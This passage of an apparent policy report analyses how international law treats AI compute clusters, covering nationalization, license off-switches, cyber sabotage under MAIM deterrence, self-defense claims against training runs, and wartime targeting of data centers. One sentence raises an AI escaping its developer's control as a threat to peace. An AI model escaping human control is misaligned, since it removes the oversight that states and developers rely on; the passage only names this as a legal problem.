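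An investment treaty may let the company bring a claim directly against the host before an international tribunal. Leeds Beckett University (2026) counts 2,660 international investment agreements, but not every pair of countries has one. The United States has had one with Bahrain since 2001, but had none with the UAE or Saudi Arabia as of 2025. An American company might still gain protection by investing through a subsidiary in a country that has such a treaty with the host.

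These treaties often require the host state to provide "full protection and security", which Hickey and colleagues explain as a duty of due diligence. The host does not guarantee that the site will survive a war. In 1990, a tribunal ordered Sri Lanka to pay $460,000 because its forces had not taken reasonable precautions during an operation that destroyed a foreign-owned shrimp farm. Amazon's case against Bahrain would be harder, since Iran carried out the attack. Amazon would have to prove that Bahrain had failed to take reasonable steps to protect the site, and a national-security exception in the treaty might still defeat the claim.

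The owner's government also has emergency powers. The US Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to give government orders priority, which could redirect a commercial cluster to military work. Outright seizure needs clearer authority. In 1952, the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized it. Congress could authorize the seizure of a joint AI project, but the United States would still owe its partners compensation, because under the United Nations articles a state cannot use its own laws to excuse a breach of its international obligations.

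### Do data embassies protect the hardware?

A data embassy stores one state's data on another state's territory, and the host agrees not to search or seize it. Estonia arranged the first one with Luxembourg in 2017. Their agreement makes the server premises inviolable and exempts them from search and requisition, much like a diplomatic mission, so it protects the machines as well as the data.

Other arrangements protect only the data. Under a 2018 Bahraini law, the law of a foreign customer's home country can govern data the customer stores in a Bahraini data center. This restricts access to the data but does not make the servers immune from seizure. Saudi Arabia proposed a law in 2025 that would allow both kinds of arrangement, including sites that a foreign government could run under its own law by agreement with the Saudi government.

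Extending Estonia's model to a commercial AI cluster would be a large step, because Luxembourg gave up power only over a small store of government records. A determined host could also break such an agreement. In 1980, the International Court of Justice ordered Iran to return the US embassy in Tehran and release the hostages, but Iran held them for another eight months.

### Case 1: a license lapses after nationalization

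Suppose a host state nationalizes a US company's data center and pays for it. The chips need a new license every 30 days, and the American authority refuses to issue any more, so the chips stop working within a month.

Refusing the license is probably lawful, because states may generally choose what they supply to one another. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that American economic measures against Nicaragua, including a 90% cut in its sugar quota, did not breach the customary ban on intervention. It also found that a US trade embargo had breached a friendship treaty with Nicaragua, so the authority would first have to check for any agreement that promised the host continued supply. If the US government instructed a private manufacturer to refuse the license, the refusal would count as an act of the United States.

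A command to burn out the chips would be much harder to justify, because the host now owns them. Even if the license only lapses, the host and the former owner could dispute compensation. The host might say it paid $3.1 billion for working chips, and the former owner might reply that the property never included a right to future licenses. The license terms could prevent that argument by stating that all licenses end when control of the site changes.

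### Hacking and bombing in peacetime

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits "the threat or use of force" against another state. A missile strike on a data center is clearly a use of force. For cyberattacks, the most influential guide is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by an international group of legal experts. Under the manual, a cyberattack is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical use of force. Malicious code that destroyed thousands of chips would probably meet that test, while code that only paused them probably would not.

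The prohibition on the use of force also covers threats. In 1996, the International Court of Justice advised that if a use of force would be unlawful, threatening it is unlawful too. This is a serious problem for MAIM, which depends on rivals openly threatening one another's AI projects. Governments have often threatened unlawful force anyway, but a state that wanted to stay within the law could openly threaten only actions it could lawfully take.

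Sabotage that falls short of force can still breach the rule against intervention, which bars a state from coercing another on matters the other is free to decide. Unless a treaty says otherwise, those matters include how large an AI model to train. MAIM's milder forms of sabotage are meant to make a rival give up its project, so they probably count as coercion. Spying on the project is different because international law does not generally prohibit espionage as such.

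States disagree about whether cyberattacks that neither coerce nor cause damage break international law. France says an unauthorized intrusion into its computer systems may violate its sovereignty. Britain does not accept that sovereignty creates a separate rule against such intrusions.

### Countermeasures and necessity

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that one state takes in response to another's breach. The United Nations articles set strict conditions:

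- The other state must have committed an international wrong, and the purpose must be to make it comply again rather than to punish it.
- The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and may not involve force.
- Its effects should be reversible as far as possible, and it must end when the other state complies.
- The injured state must first call on the other to comply. It must also give notice and offer to negotiate, unless it needs to act urgently to preserve its rights.

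These conditions favor a reversible off-switch over destruction. They also don't cover a rival that never joined an agreement, because if its training run breaks no obligation, other states have no violation to respond to.

Against such a rival, a state might instead plead necessity. It would have to prove that sabotage was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and that the sabotage did not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. A government that had contributed to the danger could not use this defense, which would probably exclude one that was itself racing to build superintelligence. The saboteur might also owe compensation, and most lawyers agree that necessity can't excuse aggression.

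### Case 2: a partner's cyberattack on a defector

Suppose a member of a joint project expels the inspectors and starts a forbidden training run. Another member hacks the cluster and cuts its speed by 80%, without damaging the chips, until the inspectors return.

This is close to a textbook countermeasure because the defector has breached a treaty, the partner aims to restore compliance, and the slowdown can end at once. The partner could also claim to be an injured party, which the United Nations articles allow when a breach radically changes the position of every other party, as cheating on a disarmament treaty would. If the treaty protected only a general interest, the partner would be acting on others' behalf, and the law on such collective countermeasures is unsettled. Estonia supports them in response to cyberattacks, while France has rejected them.

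Secrecy weakens the legal case. If the partner quietly corrupted the run, the defector might blame a software fault and have no reason to comply. Urgency can excuse a lack of notice, but under the articles the partner should still demand that the breach stop. Britain, however, says it is not always obliged to give notice before a cyber countermeasure. The partner also acts at its own risk, because it would itself have broken the law if the defection turned out to be a false alarm.

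### Could a training run count as an armed attack?

Article 51 of the Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept self-defense against an attack that is about to happen, but they disagree about how close it must be.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", which would make sabotage a form of self-defense. Scher and colleagues also invoke Article 51 in their draft, arguing that the speed and scale of the danger may require early action. The argument has some support in the *Tallinn Manual*, most of whose experts thought a state could act in the last window of opportunity to defend itself, even if the attack would not come immediately. If a finished superintelligence could disarm a rival within hours, that window might close before training ended.

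Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND disagree, calling threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", according to Hendrycks and Khoja. Mazarr describes MAIM as relying on threats of preventive war, which is war against a danger that may never arrive. The legal objection is that a training run harms nobody by itself. Even under the *Tallinn Manual*'s broader view of self-defense, a state may use force only if the other state has decided to attack, and training a powerful model is weak evidence of such a decision.

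The closest precedent supports the critics. In 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor and said it was preventing a nuclear threat. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter. Customary law could change if governments came to share Hendrycks and Khoja's view, but under current law a training run alone almost certainly isn't an armed attack.

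An AI that might escape its developer's control presents a different problem, because no state is planning an attack. The Security Council could authorize force against any threat to peace, including this one. But the United States and China, the two countries most likely to build such an AI, could each veto any resolution authorizing force against them.

### When a data center is a lawful target in war

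Once states are at war, the law of armed conflict governs each attack. It binds the aggressor and the victim equally, as Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains. An attack can therefore comply with this law even if the attacker started the war illegally.

Attackers may target only military objectives. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but the definition also applies to them as customary law. The table applies Just Security's analysis to several kinds of data center.

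| Use of the data center | Is it a military objective? |
|---|---|
| It runs targeting software for an army | Yes, if stopping it would hinder operations |
| An army has firm plans to use it | Probably |
| It trained a military model before the war but now serves only civilians | No |
| Its owner has military contracts that other sites fulfill | No |
| It stores personnel records for government park rangers | No |

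Amazon's military contracts do not by themselves justify Iran's strikes, because the attacker needs evidence about the particular site. Just Security applies the same reasoning to Ukrainian strikes on commercial warehouses in Russia, which were lawful targets only if Ukraine was right that they supplied drone parts.

The prevailing view is that an attacker who is in doubt about a site must presume it is civilian. Iranian state television said that the March strikes were meant "to identify the role" of the data centers in supporting the enemy, but an attacker has to identify a target's role before striking it.

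Experts differ on whether enough is known to judge those strikes. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told Euronews (2026) that the sites were very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) concludes only that the public record does not establish that the strikes were lawful. Just Security likewise finds too little public evidence to judge definitively. The more cautious view seems right, because nobody outside the companies and governments involved knows what was running on the servers.

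### Hospitals, banks and proportionality

Many data centers serve both civilians and armed forces. Legally, a site is either a military objective or a civilian object, since "dual-use" is not a legal category, as the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) points out. The international lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that, on the dominant view, military use of part of a facility can make all of it a military objective.

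An attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. States and lawyers disagree about which harm counts. If an attacker can't hit the military part of a building separately, the United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian part. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, would count it, including damage to servers that the attacker could identify as purely civilian.

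On both views, an attacker must consider foreseeable deaths and injuries outside the building. Harm to patients counts if the site supports a hospital's critical services, but trouble reaching a bank account counts only if it leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger. The law is unsettled on whether the attacker must also consider the destruction of civilian data or a loss of digital services that injures nobody.

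Backups can reduce both the civilian harm from a strike on a data center and the military advantage it brings, because hospitals and armies alike lose less if they can switch to a copy elsewhere. Just Security argues that striking one of several military data centers still offers a definite advantage, but a smaller one, so it justifies less civilian harm.

Governments must also take feasible precautions to protect their own civilians. South Korea keeps sensitive defense data in a dedicated center, and a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), leaves open whether the law requires such physical separation. It also warns that an army may rely on data centers in neutral countries. A strike on one would be a use of force against a state outside the war and would need its own legal basis.

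The ICRC is developing a digital emblem that would mark the computer systems of hospitals and aid groups as protected, much as a red cross marks an ambulance. Hickey and colleagues report that a prototype deployment was announced in July 2026. The emblem would help an attacker identify a hospital's systems, but it would not protect an army's servers in the same building.

### Case 3: a missile strike on a commercial AI site

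Suppose two states are at war, and one army rents 5% of a cluster of 100,000 H100s to run targeting software. The rest of the cluster serves hospitals, banks and ordinary users, and the enemy fires a missile at the data center that houses it.

The building can be a lawful target if losing those 5,000 chips would hinder the army. The United States and Israel hold that the attacker need not count the other 95,000 chips, worth about $2.9 billion, as civilian damage, while the ICRC holds that it must. Under both views, the attacker must consider the staff and any patients likely to die when hospital systems fail. If the army could move its software to another site within an hour, the military advantage would be small, and even a few expected deaths might be excessive.

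The attacker must also choose a less harmful method if one is feasible and would achieve the same result. Either a hack that cut off only the army's chips or an off-switch might qualify, so a state with a working off-switch would find it harder to justify a missile strike.

If no army uses the cluster or plans to, and the enemy wants to destroy it only because the company is training a powerful new model, the site is a civilian object even though the countries are at war. Fear of what the model might do later does not meet the test without good evidence of a planned military use.

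### Captured clusters and destruct mechanisms

An invader doesn't automatically gain the right to use a captured cluster. Under the 1907 Hague Regulations, an occupying army may not confiscate private property. It may seize privately owned communications equipment and munitions of war, but must return them and settle compensation when peace comes. No court has decided whether AI chips count as either.

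A host state has wide freedom to destroy a cluster on its own territory before an enemy arrives, though it may owe the owner compensation. A foreign owner would need the host's consent to install a destruct mechanism, and the design must account for people nearby. A 1996 protocol restricts booby-traps, defined as devices designed to kill or injure that go off unexpectedly when someone disturbs an apparently harmless object. This definition would cover a mechanism designed to kill soldiers who open a rack, but not one that destroys only the chips.
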